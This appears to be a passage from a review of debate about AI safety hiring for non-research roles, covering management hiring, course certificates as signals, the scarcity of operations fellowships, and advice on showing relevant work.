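*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* compares a researcher who became a manager with a business-school graduate who managed people at a technology company, and argues that employers wrongly favour the researcher. An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the researcher for a senior management job, because they could teach the researcher to manage but could not teach the graduate enough to set sensible research priorities. This objection is persuasive for jobs managing research teams, but much weaker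 for jobs running events, finances or recruitment.

The same hiring manager doubted that applicants need a long list of AI safety activities to prove their commitment. In their experience, people who cared about the work showed it easily, and other qualities mattered more. A course certificate is therefore a less valuable signal of motivation than BlueDot suggests, though what applicants learn on the course can still help.

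People outside research have fewer places to practise. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* counted three full-time fellowships for them, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. There are now about seven, and MATS has added a track for people who want to start organisations or train others, described in its *Founding & Field-Building*. BlueDot has advertised a six-hour operations bootcamp, but one commenter thought that was far too short, since a longer programme would teach more and require more commitment.

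Barnes's respondents strongly recommended publishing work so that employers can see what an applicant can do. This advice suits researchers better than managers. An employer commenting on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) advised people to show they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. Someone who wants to run training programmes could organise a local round of AI Safety Collab, and an employer could ask how many participants stayed to the end.
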